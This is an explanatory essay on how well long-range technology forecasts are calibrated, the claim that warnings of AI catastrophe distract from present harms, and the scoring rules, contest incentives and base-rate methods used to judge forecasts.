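# Calibration of long-range technology forecasts and their effect on attention to near-term risks

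## What calibration means and what the distraction claim says

Long-range technology forecasts are predictions about what a technology will do, or how it will affect people, ten or more years from now. Governments, companies and charities rely on them to decide what to fund and regulate. Critics doubt their accuracy, and many of these doubts concern calibration, which is how closely the probabilities people state match how often the predicted events happen. Critics of forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often also argue that dramatic talk of the far future leaves less attention for harms that people already suffer. Researchers have studied calibration for decades but have studied this distraction claim much less.

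Two statements about AI show the difficulty. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil set 2045 as the date of "the Singularity", a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". He added that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He gave no probability. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records that in 2025 the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893,346,472.

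An auditor could check the FBI's figure today by recounting the complaints. The figure is an imperfect measure of harm because it includes only what victims reported and recognized as involving AI. It comes to about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses for the year. Investment scams with a reported AI link cost victims $632 million, against more than $8 billion for investment scams overall, and the FBI infers from the gap that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. That inference is shaky, since the gap would look the same if most investment scams used no AI, but an auditor could settle the question by examining a sample of cases.

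Nobody can check Kurzweil's Singularity claim before 2045, and possibly not even then, because the claim is vague as well as distant. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the research group AI Impacts finds it unclear why the changes he expects in the early 2030s would not already count as a profound and disruptive transformation. His interview prediction that by 2020 about $1,000 would buy 10 quadrillion calculations per second is easier to check because it gives a date, a price and a quantity. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy draws the same contrast in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review of old forecasting exercises. It considers a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 precise enough to judge, but not a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, because nobody wrote down what would qualify.

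The comparison is also uneven because the FBI's number is a count, not a forecast. It would be fairer to compare the Singularity with a forecast such as "a 70% chance that the FBI will report more than $2 billion in AI-related losses for 2028". That question will resolve, meaning that it will get a definite answer under criteria fixed in advance. Present harms seem more certain than distant ones partly because people compare counts of past harms with forecasts of future ones.

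### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose that three people give probabilities for the same 100 claims about technology, and that 20 of the 100 come true.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Claims given that probability | Claims that came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Ben | 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Ben | 10% | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Cora | 95% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
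| Cora | 1% | 80 | 8 | 10% |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but she gave all 100 developments the same probability, the base rate at which comparable claims had come true in the past. Her forecasts wouldn't help a city council decide which developments to prepare for. In Open Philanthropy's extreme example, anyone can look well calibrated by repeatedly forecasting a 50% chance that a fair coin will land heads.

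Ben is calibrated too, but unlike Ann, he gave higher probabilities to a group of claims that came true more often. This ability is called discrimination, or resolution in the technical literature. Cora discriminates exactly as well as Ben, since she sorted the claims into the same two groups, but she stated 95% where 60% was right and 1% where 10% was right. Scoring formulas such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, penalize Cora for her overconfidence and Ann for her lack of discrimination.

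Cora's fault is easier to repair than Ann's. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can, in principle, always restore calibration, which they call reliability, but cannot improve resolution. A reader who knows Cora's record can replace each 95% in the table with 60% and each 1% with 10%, which gives Ben's forecasts. Relabeling can't do the same for Ann's forecasts, because she never separated the likelier claims from the less likely ones. *How to interpret a reliability table* notes that forecasters achieve both perfect calibration and perfect resolution only if they state nothing but 0% and 100% and are right every time.

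A reader can correct Cora's forecasts only because 100 of her claims have resolved. Someone whose forecasts are all about the 2040s has no such record yet, so nobody knows how far to adjust the stated numbers, or in which direction.

### Why one prediction proves little

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. Philip Dawid, in the 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, defined a forecaster as well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events given a 30% probability occur in the long run. A single event has no long-run proportion, so its outcome can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. A calibrated person who says 90% will be wrong one time in ten, and that one error looks the same as an error by someone who was bluffing.

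A small collection of forecasts is a weak test of calibration. Suppose someone assigns 70% to each of 20 unrelated claims. If they are perfectly calibrated, between 10 and 18 of the claims will come true about 97% of the time. But if such claims really come true only half the time, the number will still fall in that range more often than not. Technology forecasts are also usually related, which makes the test weaker. Kurzweil derives predictions about computers, medicine and solar power from one supposed law of accelerating progress, so if the law fails, many of the predictions are likely to fail together. Twenty such predictions therefore provide much less evidence than 20 unrelated ones.

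People still argue by example. Kurzweil expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s, when people would "overcome most major diseases". That did not happen by the end of the decade, and a critic may fairly count it as a miss. Kurzweil claimed in 2005 to have made accurate predictions for over twenty years, and blamed the famous failures of other futurists on their lack of a sound theory. Open Philanthropy found that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting is feasible rely on lists of either prescient or embarrassing examples. The people who compile these lists don't say how many predictions they chose from.

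Even a complete list of forecasts would not be enough to judge calibration if the forecasters stated no probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is perfectly calibrated if they gave each a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each 90%. Readers can't distinguish these cases from words like "will" and "could". A single outcome can be informative when the stated probability was extreme, as when the failure of a prediction held at 99.9% gives strong evidence of overconfidence, but most long-range claims include no probability.

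### When a forecast is hyperbolic

Critics often call forecasts of AI catastrophe hyperbolic. The word is useful only if it means that a forecast is more confident or more extreme than the evidence supports. If it just meant "frightening", it would apply to every warning of a large danger, including correct ones.

In this sense, a forecast's tone does not show whether it is hyperbolic. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware reported an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years under the headline *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The estimate is dramatic, but whether it is hyperbolic depends on whether the evidence supports 10%, 1%, or something smaller. Waiting ten years will do little to answer that, because even a person who gives extinction a 10% chance expects humanity to survive.

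Calibration applies equally to optimistic forecasts and to denials of risk. In his interview, Kurzweil promises an end to pollution and poverty and the "radical" extension of life, and these promises need as much support as a prediction of catastrophe. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes AI's destruction of humanity as a story that the industry has imposed. Taken literally, his title is also a forecast, and it rules out death from AI with certainty. Cora made the same mistake in the bottom row of the table, where she gave each of 80 claims a 1% chance and eight came true.

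A forecast's confidence is separate from the size of the change it describes. "A 5% chance that machines do all paid work by 2040" gives an extreme outcome a low probability, while "AI will certainly take a few more clerical jobs by 2040" expresses certainty about a small change. A critic who objects to either forecast should specify whether the evidence fails to support the probability, the date, or the size of the change.

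### Three claims that critics often merge

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX urged a slowdown in AI development and warned of a danger to humanity's existence. The columnist Natasha Lennard (2026) replied in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that such talk is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms", including the effects of data centers and of AI in war. On the same day, Ball (2026) also called such talk a distraction in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, and argued that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong.

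The debate involves at least three claims. The calibration claim holds that long-range forecasts are badly calibrated. The distraction hypothesis holds that talk of distant catastrophe reduces concern for, or action on, present harms. The misallocation claim holds that the resulting division of attention is a mistake, and that people ought to give more attention to present harms and less to distant ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 newspaper interview in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made something like all three claims. Mitchell called the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", then said that putting all the focus on it takes attention away from things that are "really important right now".

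Each claim needs different evidence. Testing calibration requires collecting forecasts that state probabilities and checking how they turned out. The distraction hypothesis is causal, so testing it requires comparing the attention present harms receive with the attention they would have received without the alarming talk. Misallocation is partly a question of values. It depends on how likely and how large each harm is, how much another hour or dollar would do to reduce it, and how much weight to give people living later.

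Any one of the claims can hold while the others fail. A badly calibrated forecast distracts nobody if everyone ignores it. If people do notice it, it may even draw attention to the whole subject, including present harms. Swoboda and colleagues, who reconstruct the distraction argument premise by premise, stress that attention is not always zero-sum. A well-calibrated forecast, meanwhile, can divert effort from present harms. If a weather service with an excellent record gives an 80% chance of a hurricane, a city may move its road crews from repairing potholes to boarding up the hospital. That diverts effort from a measured present harm, but few residents would call it a mistake.

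Misallocation can also occur without diversion. If a donor funds research on machine superintelligence instead of endowing an opera house, victims of AI fraud lose nothing they would otherwise have had, but the money might still have done more good if it had gone to them. A police force can also neglect online fraud for years because it is tedious to investigate, without any long-range forecast drawing its attention away.

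Lennard's argument avoids the calibration claim. Lennard declines to speculate about what the executives really believe and argues instead from how their warnings benefit them, noting that the warnings came just as opposition to data centers was growing. An accurate forecast could be just as convenient as an inaccurate one. But convenience is evidence of a motive, and the distraction hypothesis is about whether the warnings shift attention. Executives might hope to change the subject and fail, or change it without meaning to. Even if Ball is right about the poor record of prediction, that leaves open whether anyone's attention has moved.

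### Time horizon and severity

Much of the debate contrasts "near-term" risks with "existential" ones, but the first term describes timing and the second severity, so a risk can be both. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Writers on every side blur the terms. Swoboda and colleagues cite the AI executive Aidan Gomez, a critic of the focus on existential risk, who used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. They also cite Yoshua Bengio, who takes the danger seriously and appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms.

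Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, split the near-term/long-term distinction into four dimensions: whether researchers study today's AI systems or much more advanced ones, whether they study immediate effects or effects far in the future, whether they prefer well-understood problems or speculative ones, and whether they address harms of any size or only the largest. All four are matters of degree, and a position on one does not fix the others. For instance, present-day systems might entrench an inequality that lasts for generations. People who think only in terms of near-term and long-term camps tend to overlook such cases.

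Confusing how severe a risk is with how soon it might arrive has derailed debates about AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe a case in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about the severity of the risks from superhuman AI, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed they would come soon.

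By 2026, some of the gravest warnings were about the near future. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, reported industry warnings that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. The Citizen's editorial *AI insider warns humanity could be extinct by end of decade* (2026) relayed Jacob Coxon's warning of possible extinction by 2030 unless AI development slows. A four-year forecast is not long-range, but this one is still hard to score, because "could" fits any probability above zero and because the forecast would not apply if development slowed. No one in either camp appears to press for attention to harms that are both distant and modest, such as the cost of scrapping worn-out data centers in the 2040s.

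The FBI's fraud figures and Coxon's warning both concern the present decade. The main difference is that investigators can measure how often fraud occurs, while human extinction has no frequency to measure. A person who believes the warning is not asking anyone to neglect the living for the sake of distant generations, so they can agree with a critic who says present harms should come first. The two disagree about how probable extinction is.

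## How scoring rules reward honest probabilities, and where they fail on rare events

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against the outcome. Over enough resolved questions, it can show which of two forecasters gave better probabilities. But forecasters learn how they are graded, so a bad formula can change what they say. The meteorologist Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, warned that weather forecasters may find it easier to predict how a forecast will affect their score than to predict the weather, and may then forecast something they do not expect. Brier proposed a formula under which forecasters expect the best score when they state what they believe. Statisticians call any formula with this property a proper scoring rule.

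### The Brier and logarithmic scores

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Brier's original version also adds the squared error for the probability that the event does not happen, which doubles every score. Both versions are still in use, so a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 in some papers and 0.5 in others. All Brier scores below use the (p − y)² version.

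The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces it to the statistician I. J. Good's work of 1952. With natural logarithms, which give scores in nats, a forecast of 70% receives a penalty of 0.36 nats if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not.

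The two scores differ most for confident errors. If someone gives 99% to an event that does not happen, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score is 4.6 nats. At 99.9%, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while the log score rises to 6.9. At 100%, the Brier score reaches its maximum of 1 and the log score is infinite.

### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. They expect to score (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so their expected Brier score is

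q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the forecaster's report, p. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Reporting anything other than the honest probability, q, therefore worsens the expected score by (p − q)².

The same argument fails for absolute error, the plain distance between the probability and the outcome. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is a straight line in p, so the lowest point is always at one end. A forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting 100%:

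| Report, when the belief is 70% | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Scoring a tournament by absolute error would encourage contestants to sound certain about everything. Gneiting and Raftery discuss an equivalent rule, the linear score, which equals the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. They note that it is improper despite its intuitive appeal.

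The log score is proper because the slope of its expected value, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q. Many other scoring rules are also proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will score best in the long run under any proper rule, but different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The choice of rule is partly a matter of convention. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, observed that forecasters had little guidance on which rule to prefer.

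A proper scoring rule gives people a reason to report what they believe, but it does not make those beliefs accurate. Someone who is certain that machines will rule the world by 2040 has no reason to report less than 100%.

### Splitting the Brier score into its parts

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, showed how to divide an average Brier score into three parts:

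Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome variance.

The parts are easy to compute for the forecasts of Ann, Ben and Cora. Ann gave each of the 100 claims a 20% chance. Ben gave each claim in a group of 20 a 60% chance and each of the other 80 a 10% chance, which matched the shares that came true in each group. Cora used the same groups but gave chances of 95% and 1%.

Calibration error is the squared gap between each stated probability and the share of claims at that probability that came true, averaged over all claims. For Cora it is 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.60)² + 0.8 × (0.01 − 0.10)², or 0.031. Discrimination is the squared gap between that share and the overall share of 20%, averaged the same way. For both Ben and Cora it is 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.20)² + 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.20)², or 0.040. Outcome variance depends only on the questions, and here it is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.160.

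| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Outcome variance | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.395 |
| Cora | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.621 |

Ben scores best under both rules. Cora beats Ann on the Brier score but loses to her on the log score, the kind of reversal Waghmare and Ziegel describe. Eight claims that Cora put at 1% came true. Each added 4.6 nats to her log loss, and together they made up well over half of the total. Whether an overconfident forecaster with some insight is better than a cautious one with none depends on how much harm a confident mistake does, and choosing a scoring rule means making an assumption about that harm.

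Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a shorter way to calculate the same numbers. Correcting Cora's forecasts against her record turns them into Ben's, so her calibration error is her score minus Ben's. Her discrimination is Ann's score minus Ben's, because Ann always stated the overall frequency. This method needs only differences between scores, so it also works for the log score and others.

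The method fails when a forecaster has few resolved questions and rarely repeats a probability. If all 100 of someone's probabilities are different, each group contains one claim, and the share that came true is either 0% or 100%. Even a random guesser then gets a perfect score for discrimination. To avoid this, analysts usually pool nearby probabilities, such as everything from 60% to 70%, but Siegert points out that the three parts then no longer add up exactly to the original score.

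The overall frequency can also be too easy a benchmark. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period with a clear warming trend, using a score for temperatures instead of yes-or-no events. The forecasts appeared to discriminate almost twice as well when the benchmark was the long-run average as when it was a simple projection from the previous summer. Technology has strong trends too, so a forecaster who predicts cheaper solar panels should have to beat a simple extension of the price curve.

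Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because outcome variance differs between them. Someone who states the correct base rate will average 0.25 on questions with a 50% chance and about 0.01 on questions with a 1% chance, with no more insight in the second case. Counting correct answers has the same weakness. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that J. P. Finley reported in 1884 that over 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States had been correct. Always forecasting "no tornado" would match that figure where tornadoes occur in fewer than 5% of cases.

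### Scoring a forecast of a date

Many long-range forecasts are about when something will happen. The log score can grade a forecast that spreads probability over many years, but it depends only on the probability given to the year in which the event occurred. If two people each gave that year 1%, they get the same score, even if one thought the event was most likely a year later and the other expected it half a century later.

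The continuous ranked probability score gives credit for being close. For every year, take the probability that the forecaster gave to the event happening by the end of that year, work out its Brier score, and add up the results. In the general form the sum becomes an integral:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{T ≤ t})² dt,

where F(t) is the stated probability that the event happens by time t, T is when it happens, and 1{T ≤ t} equals 1 once it has happened and 0 before.

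Suppose someone forecasts when a fusion plant will first sell electricity to a public grid, and gives 10% by the end of 2035, 30% by 2036, 60% by 2037, 80% by 2038 and 100% by 2039. If the first sale comes in 2037, the yearly terms are 0.01, 0.09, 0.16, 0.04 and 0, for a total score of 0.30 years. A second forecaster who named 2039 with certainty would score 2.0 years, which is the size of their miss. The score can therefore be used to compare people who give probabilities with people who only give a date.

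Part of this score is available before the event. If no fusion plant is on the grid by the end of 2036, "by 2035" and "by 2036" have both resolved as "no". The first forecaster has already lost 0.10, and that loss can only grow. An organizer can fairly score the years up to a date fixed in advance, because a sum of proper scores is itself proper, as Gneiting and Raftery note.

A partial score is weak evidence, though. The rival who named 2039 has no penalty by the end of 2036 and leads until the day the plant opens, but someone who said "never" would be doing equally well. The resolved years also aren't separate tests, because one late invention causes every earlier deadline to be missed. A partial score can still show that a forecaster was too confident of an early date. Anyone who gave 90% to fusion power by 2036 has a penalty of 0.81 for that year alone.

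Allowing "never" as an answer also causes a technical problem. If a forecaster gives a 10% probability that an event will never happen and it then happens, every later year adds another 0.01 to the loss, without end. Organizers therefore need to set a final year, such as 2100, and treat everything after it as one outcome. To score probabilities for years that have not yet arrived, they need methods that don't require a known outcome.

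### Why rare events are hard to score

Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 0.1% and someone forecasts 1%. They have overstated the danger tenfold, and a government that believed them might spend ten times too much on prevention. Their expected Brier score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by (0.01 − 0.001)², which is 0.000081. On the log score the expected cost is

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.0067 nats.

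Calling a fair coin 60% likely to land heads adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score, over 120 times as much as the tenfold error about the disaster adds. Under the log score, the penalty for the coin error is only three times as large. In a tournament scored by the Brier rule, contestants who want to place well should therefore focus on questions near 50% and hardly think about the rare catastrophes. Because the rule is proper, they still do best in expectation by reporting their honest probabilities for the catastrophes, but studying those questions would barely improve their scores.

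Gneiting and Raftery describe a mathematical result that explains the difference. A town that can pay to prevent a loss should do so if the chance of the loss is higher than the price of prevention as a fraction of the loss. A forecast of 1% when the true chance is 0.1% misleads only towns for which this fraction lies between those two figures. The Brier score amounts to averaging the results of such decisions over all possible fractions with equal weight, so the range from 0.1% to 1% gets less than a hundredth of the weight. The log score gives more weight to fractions near 0% and 100%, and a fraction of 0.5% counts about 50 times as much as one of 50%.

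The log score also penalizes missing a danger more than exaggerating it. If the true chance is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the error again adds 0.000081 to the expected Brier penalty, but it adds 0.014 nats to the expected log penalty, about twice as much as saying 1% when the true chance is 0.1%. Neither score accounts for how bad the disaster would be, and people who worry about extreme losses dispute how useful probabilities are in such cases.

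Even with the log score, luck outweighs the difference between good and bad forecasts of rare events. Suppose one person says 0.1% and another says 1% for each of a series of unrelated dangers, each with a true chance of 0.1%. Whenever nothing happens, the person who said 1% scores 0.009 nats lower than the other. When a disaster happens, they score 2.3 nats higher. The gap on a single question therefore has a standard deviation of 0.073 nats, more than ten times its expected value of 0.0067. Over n questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.073/√n, so the expected gap reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, at about 470 questions.

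That threshold is only a rough guide here, because it works best when both outcomes are common. In 470 such questions, there is a 62% chance that no disaster happens. The best score then goes to whoever gave the lowest probabilities, and a person who said zero every time would get a perfect score. There is also an 8% chance of two or more disasters, in which case the person who said 1% scores better than the one who was right. By the same two-standard-error standard, the Brier score needs about 200 questions, so it contains no less evidence despite its tiny penalties. But because the penalties are so small, that evidence disappears when an organizer adds these scores to those from ordinary questions.

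A researcher might collect 470 questions about rare bank failures or industrial accidents, but can't build a similar record for human extinction, because it could happen only once and no one would be left to score the forecasts. A forecaster's record on bank failures might still be evidence of how well they judge extinction risk, but this assumes that skill carries over, and the scores can't be used to test that assumption.

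The log score gives an infinite penalty when an event that was assigned zero probability happens, and few organizers can impose such a penalty. Practical fixes tend to remove the information that matters for rare events. Decision Science News mentions one fix from 1971, in which the decision analyst Robert Winkler treated every probability below 0.001 as 0.001. Under this rule, forecasts of one in a thousand and one in a billion get the same score.

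People often judge forecasters only on the disasters that occurred. *Forecaster's Dilemma (2015)* shows that this practice is bound to discredit skilled forecasters when events are hard to predict. Suppose a certain kind of crash has a 1% chance of happening each year. A calibrated forecaster says 1% every year and an alarmist says 90%. Over all years, the calibrated forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.01 and the alarmist 0.80. In the crash years alone, the calibrated forecaster scores 0.98 and the alarmist 0.01, so journalists who look for someone who predicted the crash will find the alarmist. A critic who counts only the warnings that failed makes the reverse error, because a forecaster who always says 0% gets the best score in years without a crash.

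Weighted scoring rules are a sounder way to emphasize extreme outcomes. For a question about how much money fraudsters will steal with AI in 2035, an organizer could decide in advance to count the part of the score for losses above $50 billion ten times as much as the rest. The weight applies whether or not losses get that high, so forecasters still do best by reporting the probabilities they believe.

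### Why contests reward exaggeration

Forecasters who want the best expected score under a proper scoring rule should report the probabilities they believe. Many instead want to beat other forecasters. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modeled this goal in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* and found that a forecaster who wants to outdo a rival should typically exaggerate toward 0% or 100%.

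*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of a competition that rewards exaggeration. Two people forecast the same event, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. The first believes the event has an 80% chance, and the second reports 90%. If the first person reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, so they think they have a 20% chance of the prize. Reporting 95% would make their expected Brier score worse, but they would then win whenever the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

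Andrew Landgraf described doing something similar to win a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, run by the data science competition company Kaggle. He told Kaggle that he had modeled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. His account shows that the incentive can influence what forecasters submit, though one case is little evidence of how common the practice is.

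Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly best. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest report must do just as well as the honest one. They propose a lottery instead, in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two contestants, the organizer could start each at a 50% chance, then add half the difference between their scores to the higher scorer's chance and subtract it from the other's. In the example above, the person who believes 80% would then expect a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting 80% and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%.

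The lottery often picks the worse forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues reduce this problem with a separate lottery for each question, giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the best forecaster is almost sure to win. But this version guarantees honesty only if forecasters regard the questions as unrelated, and questions about technology rarely are. A breakthrough in batteries, for example, changes the outlook for electric cars, drones and power grids.

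*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that having many questions does not guarantee honest forecasts in an ordinary contest, although organizers have often assumed it does. In the paper's counterexample, one contestant knows the true probabilities and the others know nothing and stay close to 50%. The expert is already likely to win, and hedging reduces the risk of losing by bad luck. On 32 or more questions where the expert knows that one answer has a 90% chance, saying 70% gives a better chance of winning than saying anything close to 90%. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will stay roughly honest if both think they might win and neither can guess well what the other will say.

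Even when every forecaster is honest, luck can decide who wins a tournament. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often someone ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the best never won. The best contestants gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same score, while a few of the many weaker ones made errors that happened to lean toward the actual outcomes. When Aldous made even the best contestants less accurate, they won more often. Aldous assumed that contestants err independently, but accepts that real contestants, who read the same news, probably do not. Real tournaments have also identified forecasters with lasting skill. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*,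 report that superforecasters, the top 2% of entrants in a large forecasting project each year, remained highly accurate in later years.

Any forecaster who cares about rank has the same reason to exaggerate as the contestant who says 95%, even without a formal prize. A commentator, for example, may want to be remembered as the one who predicted an event correctly. Such an incentive could lead people with moderate private beliefs to make hyperbolic forecasts. This inference from theory applies equally to confident dismissals and predictions of doom.

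### What vague words cost

All of these scores require numerical forecasts, but many experts prefer words. Mellers and colleagues describe a case in which this did harm. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that an invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs would succeed at about 30%, but reported to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy reportedly took this to mean a higher chance. The report's writer had expected readers to take it as "not too good".

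Psychologists have found that such misreadings are common. When they asked people what probability the word "possible" stood for, the middle half of the answers spanned as much as 43 percentage points. The meaning of a phrase also changes with the subject. Most people take "a good chance" of being assaulted to mean a higher probability than "a good chance" of rain. Two people who agree that an AI disaster is "possible" may therefore have very different probabilities in mind.

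Defenders of vague language reply that precise numbers about world politics give false precision. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* by rounding each numerical forecast to the middle of the range that a verbal phrase would cover and measuring how much worse the Brier scores became. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a series of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Phrases like "we judge" divide the probability scale into two ranges, since they convey little more than that something is likely. Low, moderate and high confidence divide it into three, and official intelligence vocabularies, which run from "remote" to "almost certain", divide it into seven.

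| Group | Seven official ranges (2015) | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained teams | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| All forecasters | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

The figures are median increases in Brier score across questions. Crude wording hurt the best forecasters most, though their percentage increases are large partly because their scores were so low (a median of 0.032) that even a small absolute loss is a large relative one. Forecasters as a whole lost only about 1% when limited to seven well-defined phrases. Most of the harm came from having just two or three categories.

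Friedman and colleagues also found that people who had taken an hour of training in probability, or who worked in teams, could make finer distinctions than others. Education and numeracy made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for overall accuracy, which counts against the idea that only mathematically minded analysts should use numbers.

The results are less encouraging for very small probabilities. When the researchers rounded every forecast between 0% and 14% to the middle of that range, superforecasters' forecasts became considerably less accurate. For forecasters as a whole, the median Brier score improved slightly and the median log score improved by 7.5%, so most people's extreme forecasts were somewhat overconfident. Before computing log scores, the researchers also changed forecasts of 0% and 100%, which made up 19% of the data, to 1% and 99%, so the log-score results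 can't show whether anyone could tell a 1% risk from a zero risk.

Friedman and colleagues rounded numerical forecasts after the fact instead of asking people to forecast in words, so they measured the information lost to vague categories but not the further confusion when readers misinterpret a phrase. The forecasts they studied looked ahead only 76 days on average. The benefit of precision held across the tournament's different horizons, but none of the questions ran for several years. No one has tested whether people can usefully distinguish 20% from 30% for an event in the 2040s.

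## How to use base rates for a change without precedent

Some long-range forecasts concern events that have never happened, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasters can't look up how often such an event has occurred, so they use the frequency of comparable events. They usually choose a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to compare, and count how often a comparable event happened among them. They then convert that base rate to the period of the forecast and adjust for whatever is particular to the case. Forecasters disagree far more about which cases to compare and how much to adjust than about the counting and converting, which are mostly arithmetic.

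### The outside view

People rarely start from base rates unprompted. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers tend to treat their problem as unique and base predictions on their own plans and scenarios, which makes the predictions too optimistic. They called this the inside view. Someone who takes the outside view sets the details aside at first and asks how similar cases turned out.

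*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example from Kahneman's career. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated that the work would take 18 to 30 months. When a colleague asked about comparable teams, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in this case a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly what range to expect.

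Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. Rail projects in his database cost on average 44.7% more than planned. From the spread of overruns in 46 of them, he calculated that planners should raise a rail budget by 40% to have an even chance of staying within it, and by 57% to have an 80% chance. In 2004 consultants applied these figures to a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected it to cost about £320 million, including an allowance for overruns. The rail figures implied a budget of £357 million for an even chance and £400 million for an 80% chance.

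The evidence for reference class forecasting is generally favorable but mixed. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found many in which the method beat conventional estimates. But a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would have screened out good dams as well as bad ones, with no overall economic gain. The projects in a narrow reference class are more similar to the one being forecast, but there are fewer of them, so their average is less reliable.

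Dams and railways have many completed predecessors, but Flyvbjerg accepts that a suitable reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. He also accepts that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any in the past.

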